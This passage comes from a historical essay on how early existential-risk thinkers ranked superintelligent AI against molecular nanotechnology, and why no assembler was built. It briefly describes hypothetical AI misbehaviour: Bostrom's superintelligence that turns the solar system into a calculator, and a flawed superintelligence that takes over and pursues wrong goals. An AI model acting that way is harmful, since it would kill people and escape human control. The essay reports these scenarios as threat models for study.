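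Den Otter developed his argument that July in *Re: IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity* (den Otter, 1999), pointing out that Yudkowsky's dates put nanotechnology in 2015 and AI in 2020. He argued that if nanotechnology was as dangerous as Yudkowsky thought, five years was ample time for it to wipe out civilisation before any AI could help. This was a good objection to relying on AI at the then-current rate of progress, though Yudkowsky could answer that the purpose of his plan was to close that gap.

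He thought AI was worse because people could run from nanotechnology, hide from it or even fight it successfully, so they could survive some mistakes. They could do none of this against a superhuman AI. He called intelligence the ultimate weapon and "infinitely more dangerous than stupid nanites" (tiny machines). This is a serious argument because it depends only on people having less chance of recovering if AI went wrong, not on AI arriving first or being more likely to go wrong. Its weak point is the assumption that people could escape nanotechnology. Yudkowsky rejected that assumption, and escape depended on building a self-sufficient colony in time.

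Den Otter, however, objected to any superhuman mind other than himself, including an uploaded human, and wanted to delay the Singularity until he could become one. Protecting humanity was not his main aim. He would have used AI only as a last resort. His posts show that someone in these circles had ranked AI first by 1999, but not how many others agreed.

By January 2000, one argument was that, without hard evidence either way, people had to assume a 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: >H Re: transhuman-digest V1 #562*, replied, "That's good enough for me!" He reasoned that a nanowar would wipe everyone out if nobody created a Power (a superhuman intelligence), and that uploading would come only after nanoweapons, whereas an AI could run on Blue Gene, a supercomputer that IBM was developing.

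The two men could accept the same odds for AI and still disagree about what to do. Rushing to build AI makes sense if humanity is more likely to survive with it than without it. If the chance of surviving AI was 50%, rushing was right only if the chance of surviving without it was lower, and Yudkowsky believed it was close to zero. Someone who thought people had an 80% chance of surviving nanotechnology should have wanted to wait. Yudkowsky's case for accepting an even chance of extinction from AI therefore depended almost entirely on his forecast of nanowar, for which he had little evidence.

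### Bostrom's ranking

Bostrom published a much more systematic list in 2002. He divided existential risks into four categories and ranked the risks in each roughly by probability. Among the sudden extinctions, which he called "bangs", he ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. The shutdown of a computer simulation that people may be living in was third, and badly programmed superintelligence was fourth. Engineered disease was fifth and accidental grey goo was sixth. The remaining bangs were, in order, a catch-all for unforeseen dangers, physics experiments, natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming.

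His example of badly programmed superintelligence was a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The mistake is to treat a step towards a goal as the highest goal.

Bostrom wrote that he meant the order more as "a basis for further discussion" than as a firm claim. He gave no probabilities for the individual risks, so the gap between first place and fourth could be large or tiny. His entry for deliberate misuse also covers both a terrorist who releases replicators and an arms race between states with nanotechnology, and each might have ranked lower if he had listed them separately.

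Superintelligence also appears in his other categories. A "shriek" is a future in which an advanced successor to present-day humanity exists but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. He named three shrieks. In the first, an uploaded person becomes superhumanly intelligent before anyone else can and imposes his own preferences on the world. In the second, a flawed superintelligence takes over and carries out the wrong goals. In the third, a repressive government rules the world, which a small group might bring about by controlling the first superintelligence. None is a nanotechnology disaster, although an upload that took over might perfect nanotechnological designs along the way.

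He thought the shrieks had "substantial probability", but he did not say whether they were more or less likely than the bangs. He therefore ranked nanotechnology above AI as a cause of sudden extinction, but not as an existential risk overall. A reader who added up all the ways superhuman minds could ruin the future might reasonably have ranked those minds above nanotechnology.

Nanotechnology is again the most urgent case in the paper's discussion of policy. Bostrom asked what governments should do if a leading laboratory developed a general assembler, designs for dangerous replicators were already on the internet, and other laboratories were close behind. He thought governments would have to stop the technology from spreading until defences were ready. If a country refused to cooperate and persuasion failed, he was prepared to accept force, even a preemptive strike.

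Bostrom's audience may have had some influence on this emphasis, though the list was his own. He presented an early version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001, and the people he thanked for comments included Gubrud, Freitas and Treder, who had all worked on the dangers of nanotechnology.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

In the same paper Bostrom introduced differential technological development, the proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed protective ones so that the protective ones arrive first. He doubted that governments could permanently ban a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal if it released replicators that work in the wild. He thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive than over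 whether they arrive. He recommended deploying defences against nanotechnology weapons before many independent groups had them. In biotechnology, he recommended promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors and delaying the development of biological weapons.

He then applied the idea to superintelligence, and argued that people should want it early despite its dangers, which they would have to face at some point anyway. A superintelligence could advise them on policy. It could also speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the period in which dangerous replicators existed without adequate defences. Getting nanotechnology first, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

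Bostrom gave no figures, but a simple calculation shows the assumptions his argument depends on. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence, whenever it comes, and that its chance of surviving nanotechnology is 50% without a superintelligence's help and 90% with it. Humanity's chance of surviving both is then 45% (0.5 × 0.9) if superintelligence comes first and 25% (0.5 × 0.5) if nanotechnology does.

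These invented numbers favour AI first because they leave out any benefit from waiting. If people used the extra years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and this raised their chance of surviving it from 50% to 95%, their chance of surviving both technologies with nanotechnology first would be 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. In this example, waiting is better only if it raises the chance of surviving superintelligence above 90%. Bostrom considered the separate question of whether nanotechnology itself, rather than the delay, would make superintelligence safer.

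Developing nanotechnology first could make superintelligence more dangerous. Nanotechnology might leave people little time to prepare, because it could provide the computers for a crude, brute-force AI of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. The two technologies might then arrive almost together, with the AI controlled by whoever had the best hardware.

The claim about the period of vulnerability is less certain. A superintelligence that speeds up all of nanotechnology will also help someone build the replicators sooner. People benefit only if the defences follow the replicators more quickly than they otherwise would, and if whoever controls the superintelligence uses it for defence. Drexler had made a similar assumption when he imagined a well-meaning leader controlling the fast engineering systems.

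The main exception Bostrom mentioned was that nanotechnology might be worth having first if it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds rather than by programming an AI, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. Yudkowsky had considered this order hopeless, since he expected nanotechnological weapons long before anyone could upload a mind. But they agreed that superintelligence was worth pursuing partly because nanotechnology was so dangerous.

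### The 2008 survey

In 2008 the two subjects still had similar standing. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, included Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and Phoenix and Treder's chapter on nanotechnology. This shows that the editors thought both subjects deserved a place, but not which risk they considered worse.

A conference in Oxford that July produced some numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the results of an informal survey that asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The medians were as follows:

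| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
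| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

Participants rated nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI as tied for the most likely cause of extinction. They thought nanotechnology weapons were more likely to kill a million people, or a billion, but gave AI a relatively high chance of killing everyone if it killed many people. For AI, the median estimate for extinction was half the median for a million deaths and equal to the median for a billion. For nanotechnology weapons, it was a fifth of the median for a million deaths and half the median for a billion. Dividing medians is crude, but the pattern fits den Otter's view that people could recover from nanotechnology more easily than from a hostile AI.

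The participants also thought nanotechnology weapons were more likely than nanotechnology accidents to cause extinction, with a median estimate ten times higher. Bostrom likewise ranked deliberate misuse well above grey goo.

These numbers are weak evidence about the risks. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take them with a grain of salt. They left out blank answers, which could have raised the medians, since some people might have left a question blank because they thought the probability was zero. They also warned about biases, including people's tendency to give a higher total probability when a danger is divided into separate parts. They did not state how many people answered. The respondents had all chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, so we can't infer from the survey what scientists in general believed.

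The categories overlap as well. The median chance of extinction was 5% for nanotechnology weapons but 4% for all wars, even though war is an obvious use for such weapons. Participants may have been thinking of terrorists, or may have left out future weapons when answering about war. The tie at 5% may not mean much either, since people tend to choose round numbers when guessing.

The survey is more useful as a record of priorities, because it shows that a group interested in catastrophic risks still took nanotechnology weapons at least as seriously as AI in 2008. When the organisers asked what policymakers should do about emerging technologies such as nanotechnology and AI, some participants wanted governments to avoid funding them. Others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would get the technologies first and could use them against other risks.

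## Why was no assembler built?

In July 2008, when participants in the Oxford survey rated nanotechnology weapons as likely as superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, nobody had used mechanosynthesis to build even a speck of diamond. Drexler's scientific critics think this was because the work is extremely hard, and perhaps partly impossible. His supporters think it was because established scientists dismissed molecular nanotechnology without studying it, and governments then spent their "nanotechnology" budgets on something else.

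The reason no assembler was built affects how we should judge the people who worried about nanotechnology. If the science was too hard, they badly misjudged how soon the danger could arrive. But a determined government could still bring the danger back if the research only lacked funding.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and credited it with starting his own work in nanotechnology. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), a *Scientific American* article that Finney excerpted in a mailing-list post, Smalley asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive and answered "never".

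Smalley argued that a robot arm inserting an atom would also disturb the atoms around it, because the electrons that hold an atom in place respond to the exact positions of all the atoms nearby. He concluded that the robot would need another arm to control each neighbouring atom. But the reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre across, and the arms are also made of atoms, so they would not all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would often cling to the arm carrying it, so the arm could not release it in the right spot.

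Drexler replied that nobody had proposed fingers of this kind. In an open letter the Foresight Institute published in 2003, he wrote that he had always proposed to position reactive molecules rather than handle individual atoms. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without a finger for every atom. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours while the molecule reacts, so nothing else needs to hold them.

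*Chemical & Engineering News* printed this letter and three more that December, and Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. An illustration from Drexler showed how a tool might release its load. The tool pushes a reactive carbon group into a strained bond on the workpiece, twists 90 degrees to break one part of the double bond still holding the carbon to the tool, and pulls away to break the rest.

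Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. He also argued that enzymes work only in water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce crystals of silicon, steel or most other materials of modern industry. The first claim was wrong, since chemists had found in the 1980s that some enzymes keep working in almost dry organic solvents, though those enzymes don't make silicon or steel either.

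Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. It would use what he called machine-phase chemistry, in which machinery prevents most unwanted reactions by controlling where molecules meet. The machinery could also hold two molecules in the best position while they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times per second. Drexler claimed that, with well-chosen molecules, the reactions would be as reliable as a computer switching its bits. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer would choose other molecules, another position or another target.

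In his last letter, Smalley attacked this freedom to choose. He agreed that two molecules will react if a robot arm pushes them together, but said they will usually react in the wrong way. The atoms have to follow a particular path through a huge number of possible arrangements, and an arm that can move in only a few directions cannot guide them along it. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

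The argument about fingers does not prove that assemblers are impossible. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, even Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who doubts much of Drexler's programme, said that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis and raised flawed objections to its physical chemistry. Smalley's point about the short list is much harder to dismiss, because only calculations and experiments can show how many reactions work. None of the specialists who later spoke to Open Philanthropy suggested that the letters had settled whether Drexler's kind of manufacturing is feasible.

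### Heat, surfaces and friction

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, raised more specific objections. He agrees with Drexler that living cells prove nanoscale machines can work, but he has doubts about machines with tiny gears and bearings, which copy the principles of ordinary mechanical engineering. *NanoDebate* (2005), the record of a public debate held in Nottingham that year, includes the same general point, that biological machines can look mechanical in a simulation but work on a different principle because physics looks different at that scale. After the debate, Jones listed his objections in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* on his blog, Soft Machines.

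One problem is heat, which makes a nanoscale gear constantly flex and change size, but such machinery needs parts that fit closely. Drexler had calculated in *Nanosystems* that the tip of a molecular arm could stay within less than an atom's width of its target. Jones accepted the method but pointed out that Drexler had applied it only to the arm. In a complete machine, the mountings and neighbouring parts would wobble too.

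A reply in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, is that probe microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. This is good evidence that heat does not prevent precise positioning. But a probe microscope is a large instrument that moves one tip, so its success is much weaker evidence that thousands of tiny parts could mesh while all of them shake.

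Jones also doubted that the parts would keep their shape. The designers used software that treats a structure as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and none of the bonds bends too far. But the atoms at a real surface often rearrange into a different pattern, which physicists call reconstruction. Tiny machine parts are mostly surface, and many of the designs also have strained bonds. Jones cited evidence that some small diamond clusters are most stable with a coating of graphite-like carbon.

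Jones thought friction would make this worse. Small machines have a lot of surface for their volume, and the moving parts of tiny mechanical devices on silicon chips often stick. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that a sliding bearing would not work in such a device today. Jones agreed that clean diamond surfaces should slide easily, but said that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much lower than those from molecular simulations where the two could be compared directly. Since a nanofactory would have an enormous internal surface and run at high power, even low friction could heat the parts and make them more likely to rearrange.

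Freitas and Merkle answered a later article by Jones that made similar points in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008). They said most diamond nanocrystals do not turn to graphite if other atoms, such as hydrogen, cap the loose bonds on the surface. They also said that experiments had demonstrated superlubricity, in which two surfaces slide with almost no friction because their atoms do not line up. Both replies are reasonable for a finished bearing, but they help less with gears, whose teeth have to catch on each other, or with a part under construction, where a tool must uncap some bonds before it can add atoms.

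The factory would also need a motor. Drexler had sketched an electric one that moves charge between different materials across a tiny gap. Electrons would have to tunnel across it, and a tunnelling current typically changes about tenfold when the gap changes by a tenth of a nanometre. The design therefore needs very precise positioning, which again raises the problem of heat. Jones wanted someone to specify the materials and design the motor atom by atom.

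A nanofactory would also have to let raw materials in while keeping everything else out. Stray molecules of oxygen or water would bond to exposed parts and damage them, so the machinery would have to work in an extremely good vacuum. Drexler's supporters pointed out that cells have pumps that select particular molecules. Jones replied that those pumps work because they are flexible, and that a cell can tolerate their mistakes. A nanofactory could tolerate far fewer. To make a one-kilogram product out of carbon, it would take in roughly 10²⁵ molecules, and if one in a billion were the wrong kind, about 10¹⁶ contaminants would get inside. Several filters in a row could reduce this number, but Jones wanted to see an atom-by-atom design for such a filter.

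Jones presented these objections as questions for research, and they do not show that a nanofactory is impossible. In a comment under the post, he compared his list to a referee's report on a $50 million proposal to develop molecular nanotechnology. He said he would reject the proposal but award $2 million for preliminary studies and look at the results after two years.

### What the experiments achieved

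The probe microscope is the closest existing thing to an assembler's arm. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer used one to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface. But *Molecular manufacturing*, on diyhpl.us, notes that they worked a few degrees above absolute zero and that the atoms did not form covalent bonds, the strong bonds that hold a material like diamond together.

Most later work also involved pushing atoms around on a surface. GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* mentions two exceptions. In 1999 Wilson Ho's group attached carbon monoxide to single iron atoms, and in 2000 a group led by Karl-Heinz Rieder and Gerhard Meyer split two small molecules and joined the pieces into a larger one. Both groups used the microscope's electric current or field, so the reactions were not purely mechanical. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan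 used mechanical force alone to pull a single silicon atom out of a silicon surface and put one back. Researchers later learned to swap a tin atom on a microscope's tip for a silicon atom in the surface.

Drexler's nanofactory designs relied mainly on diamond and similar materials because they are very stiff. In 2004 Freitas proposed a way to begin building diamond with a probe microscope. The microscope's tip would hold a molecule that carries two carbon atoms and presses them onto a diamond surface. A molecule that small needs a handle, so Freitas suggested growing a diamond pyramid from hot gas around one end of it.

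Moriarty, who knew this kind of work from his own laboratory, criticised the scheme in a long correspondence with Chris Phoenix. Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* reports that he thought the diamond would probably not grow into the pyramid Freitas needed. Freitas's alternative was to lower a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and let the two bond, but he had said himself that this would make an inferior tool, because nobody could properly control where or at what angle the molecule attached.

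Moriarty's wider complaint was that *Nanosystems* describes gears and factories in detail but gives little attention to the basic reactions that would build them. When he questioned one reaction in the book, Drexler answered that engineers could simply choose another. This is fair if plenty of alternatives exist, but every reaction that fails narrows the range of things an assembler could make, and Drexler had promised a very wide range.

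At the Nottingham debate, Moriarty pointed out that nobody had carried out even the simplest step, pulling a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. Hydrogen normally caps the surface, so a machine has to remove some of it before adding carbon. He then decided to attempt the experiments himself. According to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis for atomically precise nanotechnology to be explored experimentally*, a British government research council gave him £1.53 million, then about $3 million, for five years of work from October 2008. He aimed to test whether a probe microscope in an ultra-high vacuum could build diamond structures atom by atom.

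About halfway through the project, IEEE Spectrum reported that the work on diamond was going badly and the work on silicon somewhat better. When an audience member at a 2013 Foresight Institute conference asked Moriarty what had happened to the diamond programme, he replied that diamond surfaces are very difficult to create and to image. An experimenter needs a flat, clean surface and has to see its individual atoms before trying to move them, and large flat areas with few defects are much easier to prepare on silicon. Foresight Institute's *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface* describes one result from the silicon work, in which the group used the tip to move pairs of atoms.

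The group also had to know which atoms were at the end of the tip, since these take part in the reaction. One solution is to attach a fullerene to the tip and scan it over a single atom that protrudes from the surface. The atom then acts as the probe, and the image shows the five carbon atoms at the end of the fullerene.

The diamond project came closest to directly testing whether money was the main obstacle. In an appeal to investors on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, an organisation concerned with existential risks, Freitas had estimated that about $5 million over five years could achieve primitive diamond mechanosynthesis if there were no major technical hitches. Moriarty had the same amount of time and about 60% of the money. He got stuck on making and imaging the diamond surface, well before he could test most of the chemistry that Smalley and Drexler had argued about. That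 supports the view that the work itself was hard. But this was only one project, and a larger budget might have paid for a team dedicated to preparing diamond.

In 2014, Moriarty still thought that atomically precise manufacturing was probably possible in principle for a fairly narrow range of materials, with silicon more promising than diamond. He did not believe anyone could extend it to large objects made of arbitrary materials. Nobody had built a three-dimensional object one atom at a time while controlling the path of every atom. He thought, optimistically, that researchers might use probe microscopes to build very small objects this way in about 30 years, but that the method would not scale up.

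Scaling up is hard even with molecules that assemble themselves, although huge numbers of them can do so at once. Moriarty said researchers had very little idea how to get from structures 20 nanometres across to ones a millimetre across. The larger structure has about 125 trillion times the volume, and the builder has to find and correct errors throughout it.

### Who got the nanotechnology money

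Drexler's supporters can reply that almost nobody was trying to build one. Jones had written of 15 years of "intense research", and Freitas and Merkle answered that the correct figure was zero for diamond nanomachinery, as opposed to nanotechnology in general. The budgets support their answer. Open Philanthropy found that the US National Nanotechnology Initiative was to receive more than $1.5 billion in the 2015 federal budget. In 2013 the Foresight Institute had an income of $814,135, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Freitas and Merkle worked, had $2,194.

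President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 and proposed about $500 million for its first year. Scientists such as Smalley had campaigned for a national programme during the 1990s, mostly to develop new materials and devices. MIT Technology Review reported that a growing number of researchers expected enormous benefits from controlling the structure of materials down to a few atoms. It also noted that Smalley directed a new $33 million centre for such work at Rice. The initiative defined nanotechnology by size, so existing research in chemistry, physics and materials science qualified if it dealt with small enough structures. This work could also produce results soon. In *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones expected more and more products from it within five years.

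Smalley and others who wanted this funding had a reason to distance themselves from Drexler. Baum reported that Smalley thought talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for the field, especially after Joy's article and Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a novel about a swarm of runaway nanomachines. Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* quotes Smalley's contribution to an official report on the social effects of nanotechnology, where he called self-replicating nanorobots "an impossible, childish fantasy". His concern about public support would have given him a motive to call them impossible, although he may also have been right.

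Drexler told Smalley that the "dangerous illusion" that molecular manufacturing was infeasible had slowed American progress. He saw a nanofactory as an engineering goal, like a spacecraft, that needed a complete design and a coordinated effort to develop parts that work together. Unconnected science projects could not produce one, in his view. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) described US policy as excluding molecular assembly.

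The New Atlantis (2004) went further and claimed that politicians who voted to fund nanotechnology thought they were paying for Drexler's vision. If so, his ideas helped raise money that other people spent. But it is hard to know what the legislators had in mind, and the magazine sided with Drexler on the science.

The engineer J. Storrs Hall gives the most hostile account in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* He thinks large public budgets help established researchers take control of a field and shut out newcomers. In his telling, the new money started a fight within academia, which materials scientists won by adopting the name "nanotechnology" for their own work and ruining the reputation of Drexler's. He says this was easier than making progress. Hall had taken part in the fight himself, signing a rebuttal to Smalley in 2001 with Drexler and six others.

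Hall's account explains fairly well why the initiative left out molecular manufacturing, but not why nobody built an assembler. The initiative began 14 years after *Engines of Creation* and 8 years after *Nanosystems*, and American materials scientists had no control over laboratories in Britain or Japan. Private funding did not produce one either. In 1997 the software entrepreneur James Von Ehr founded Zyvex to build an assembler, but the company turned to tools and materials that it could sell.

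In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), Jones said he thought progress was slow mainly because the science was difficult, and he rejected the idea that opponents had held the field back. He estimated that scanning tunnelling microscopy, a crucial part of the route that starts with probe microscopes, had received around £1 billion. Eigler's work had attracted interest and investment, but both declined when the hoped-for advances did not come. But Jones thought that competition and specialisation in American science worked against grand visions like Drexler's, and that pressure for quick returns limited funding for long and uncertain projects.

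His £1 billion does not measure spending on assemblers, since most users of these microscopes wanted to study surfaces, not build things. But the money did put the basic instrument into many laboratories. Building a small solid object atom by atom would have made a group famous, so it is significant that no group did so.

Jones also said on his blog that very few scientists applied for money to work on molecular nanotechnology because very few thought it had "the remotest chance of working". This makes the two explanations hard to separate, because doubts about the science kept people from applying, and without their experiments nobody could show whether the doubts were justified. Moriarty said that few nanoscientists knew Drexler's work well, so many probably judged it by its reputation. Yet Moriarty, himself a public sceptic, proposed specific experiments to test Drexler's work and won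 a grant for them.

### What the official reviews found

In 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology. They wrote that they had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that machines like Drexler's were possible, and no interest in developing them from mainstream scientists or industry. Open Philanthropy points out that only two pages of the report discussed the subject. Those pages cited the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, and they seem to have been about the small free-standing assemblers Drexler described in 1986 rather than nanofactories. The report is therefore weak evidence about whether the idea could work, though it is good evidence that mainstream scientists and industry did not take it seriously.

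The American review was more thorough. President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in December 2003, two days after the exchange between Drexler and Smalley appeared. The act required the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the nanotechnology initiative every three years. The first review also had to study whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible for manufacturing at the molecular scale. In self-assembly, molecules come together without a machine to position them, so the wording did not clearly cover the molecular manufacturing that Drexler had proposed and wanted independently reviewed.

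The Council's committee considered his proposal anyway, in four pages of *A Matter of Size* (2006). It found the subject difficult to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in experiments, and because Drexler's questions about what future technology could do fell outside both ordinary science and ordinary engineering. The committee identified no specific error in his calculations, but concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that such systems could eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theoretical models.

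Both sides could find support in the committee's findings. The committee did not endorse Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible, and Drexler's supporters could say that an official body had asked for the experiments they wanted. But the whole idea depends on the quantities the committee called unpredictable. A nanofactory that made too many errors, or handled only a few reactions, would not give anyone abundant cheap goods or a sudden military advantage.

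Nine years later, Open Philanthropy still found no focused research programme on atomically precise manufacturing, in the United States or elsewhere. This is the best evidence for the claim that the field was neglected, because the experiments the committee recommended would have cost little compared with the initiative's budget.

### The technology in 2026

Researchers have made a lot of progress in atomically precise fabrication since then, mostly without trying to build assemblers. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) surveys this progress up to August 2024. In one technique, a scanning tunnelling microscope removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface. The bare spots can serve as tiny wires and logic gates, or researchers can add phosphorus atoms there to make parts for experimental quantum computers. The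 microscope usually knocks the hydrogen off with electrons instead of pulling it off mechanically, and the result is a pattern in or on a crystal, not a free-standing machine. Shvydun and colleagues regard scaling up as a huge barrier, because larger structures create many more chances for error.

In DNA origami, a form of DNA nanotechnology, short strands fold a long strand of about 7,000 units into a chosen shape. A small laboratory batch contains about a trillion copies. Researchers have made boxes, gears and rotors this way. A typical flat piece covers 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres and has about 200 points where they can attach other molecules. These points are roughly seven nanometres apart, a distance of dozens of atoms, which is much too far apart to build diamond.

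Protein design, which was out of reach in 1986, has advanced the most. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a shape unlike any found in nature, and Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for such work. The other half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. Since about 2022, AI programs have also generated designs for new proteins, which researchers then make and test.

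Drexler's first stage, the design of new proteins, has therefore largely happened. For the next stage, he suggested to Open Philanthropy a printer of biological molecules that would move in steps of about a nanometre. Its parts would not be stiff enough to position small molecules accurately. Jones also prefers to start with soft materials, but he doesn't see how anyone could get from them to diamond machines in a vacuum, because the two need incompatible environments and different design principles. He said, though, that he could not rule this out on specific technical grounds.

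A few companies still work on the route that starts with probe microscopes. Zyvex Labs, a successor to Von Ehr's company, sells equipment for making atomically precise patterns on silicon. The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies has worked on mechanosynthesis and holds patents that list Freitas and Merkle as inventors. Neither company has announced anything close to an assembler.

### Difficulty or neglect?

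Technical difficulty explains why no assembler exists in 2026 better than lack of money does. The only well-documented attempt to build diamond atom by atom stalled on preparing the surface. Silicon is easier to work with and has had decades of research and much more money, but that research still hasn't led to machines that build three-dimensional objects. More money for diamond would probably have produced more experiments and perhaps some very small structures, but a nanofactory also needs motors, filters, error correction and a way to copy itself. Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a transformative or dangerous form of the technology might take only a decade with substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Nobody has met those conditions, so their estimate is untested, but none of the other three specialists who spoke to Open Philanthropy expected it so soon.

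Neglect helps explain why the basic questions are still open. Jones's $2 million of preliminary studies would have covered many of them, including whether the proposed parts keep their shape and how much heat they produce.

To separate the two explanations properly, a funder would have to pay several good groups for perhaps ten years to work towards goals fixed in advance. Jones thought about £10 million a year would be enough for progress on the softer nanotechnology he favours. For diamond, the groups could first try to remove one chosen hydrogen atom, then add carbon in its place, and repeat this a thousand times while recording every error. If they quickly solved the problem of preparing diamond and found many reliable reactions, that would suggest Drexler was right about the lack of money. Smalley's short list would look more accurate if they mastered a few reactions and then found that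 most of the others failed for different reasons.

Success with diamond would not show that the method can scale. An experimenter can watch one tip and correct its mistakes by hand, but a nanofactory would need trillions of arms that work without supervision. A better test of scaling would be a machine with two or three molecular arms that can make a working copy of one of them.

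## Why did the people who feared nanotechnology turn to other risks?

The organisations that warned about molecular nanotechnology were busiest between about 2003 and 2008. The most active of them had gone fairly quiet by 2009, several years before AI safety work attracted much money. This timing counts against the simplest explanation, that people shifted their attention to AI, at least for the first part of the decline.

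### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

In its launch announcement, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (2003) hoped for a world in which people use nanotechnology widely for good and effective administration limits malicious use. The blog Futurismic later reproduced the positions that Phoenix and Treder published that year, including "The situation is urgent".

In 2005 the centre could still attract well-known people. IEET's *Treder Forms Task Force to Study Societal Implications of Nanotech* (2005) lists Bostrom, Kurzweil and the science-fiction writer David Brin as members of a new group on the technology's social effects. (The IEET is the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Bostrom then chaired.) Treder said progress towards desktop molecular manufacturing had sped up since he and Phoenix started. He pointed to the announcement of a technology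 roadmap, but a roadmap is a plan for research and gives little evidence of whether the research will work.

During 2007, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wrote eight scenarios about near futures with molecular manufacturing, which Treder described in the centre's column on the website Nanotechnology Now. In the same column, in February 2007, Phoenix predicted that targeted development programmes would probably start within five to ten years, or between 2012 and 2017. Open Philanthropy looked for such a programme in 2015 and found none.

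The tone changed in August 2008, when Treder wrote that the founders had set out to help establish that molecular manufacturing was feasible, argue that it would transform society, and warn that it might arrive soon. He thought they now needed to "step back and look at the bigger picture". His next column was about engineering the climate. The series ended that November with a piece on a British report about governing new technologies.

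At about the same time, Treder took a full-time job as managing director of the IEET, and a small organisation can easily lose momentum when one person changes jobs. Hughes (2011), in *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012*, announced that Treder was stepping down after three years, so he probably started around the end of 2008. Hughes had recruited him because a promotion at Hughes's college left Hughes less time to run the institute. Treder did not leave to work on AI. The IEET's plans for 2012 included conferences on the moral brain, secularisation and enhancing the intelligence of animals.

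The same announcement shows that Bostrom was turning to superintelligence. He was giving up the chairmanship, and Hughes looked forward to his "much anticipated" work on the subject and its catastrophic risks. Bostrom had joined Treder's nanotechnology group six years earlier.

Phoenix was still listed as the centre's director of research in 2014, but he was not optimistic about the field. He told GiveWell that, unless a secret project existed, the world was spending only about $1 million a year on atomically precise manufacturing. He said that scientists who worked on it had begun to have career problems in the mid-1990s, and that he knew of no promising way to reduce the scepticism they faced. The field had thus started to lose researchers almost a decade before he and Treder founded the centre to warn about the technology.

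### The Foresight Institute's money

Foresight survived, and it is now much richer than it was in its quiet years. Tax filings in ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute* give these figures:

| Year | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2010 | $136,880 | $131,233 |
| 2012 | $182,511 | $150,780 |
| 2013 | $814,135 | $209,328 |
| 2014 | $223,038 | $308,229 |
| 2015 | $173,114 | $255,901 |
| 2018 | $430,270 | $479,059 |
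| 2020 | $501,957 | $402,505 |
| 2022 | $2,404,522 | $1,966,829 |
| 2024 | $9,356,634 | $3,749,519 |

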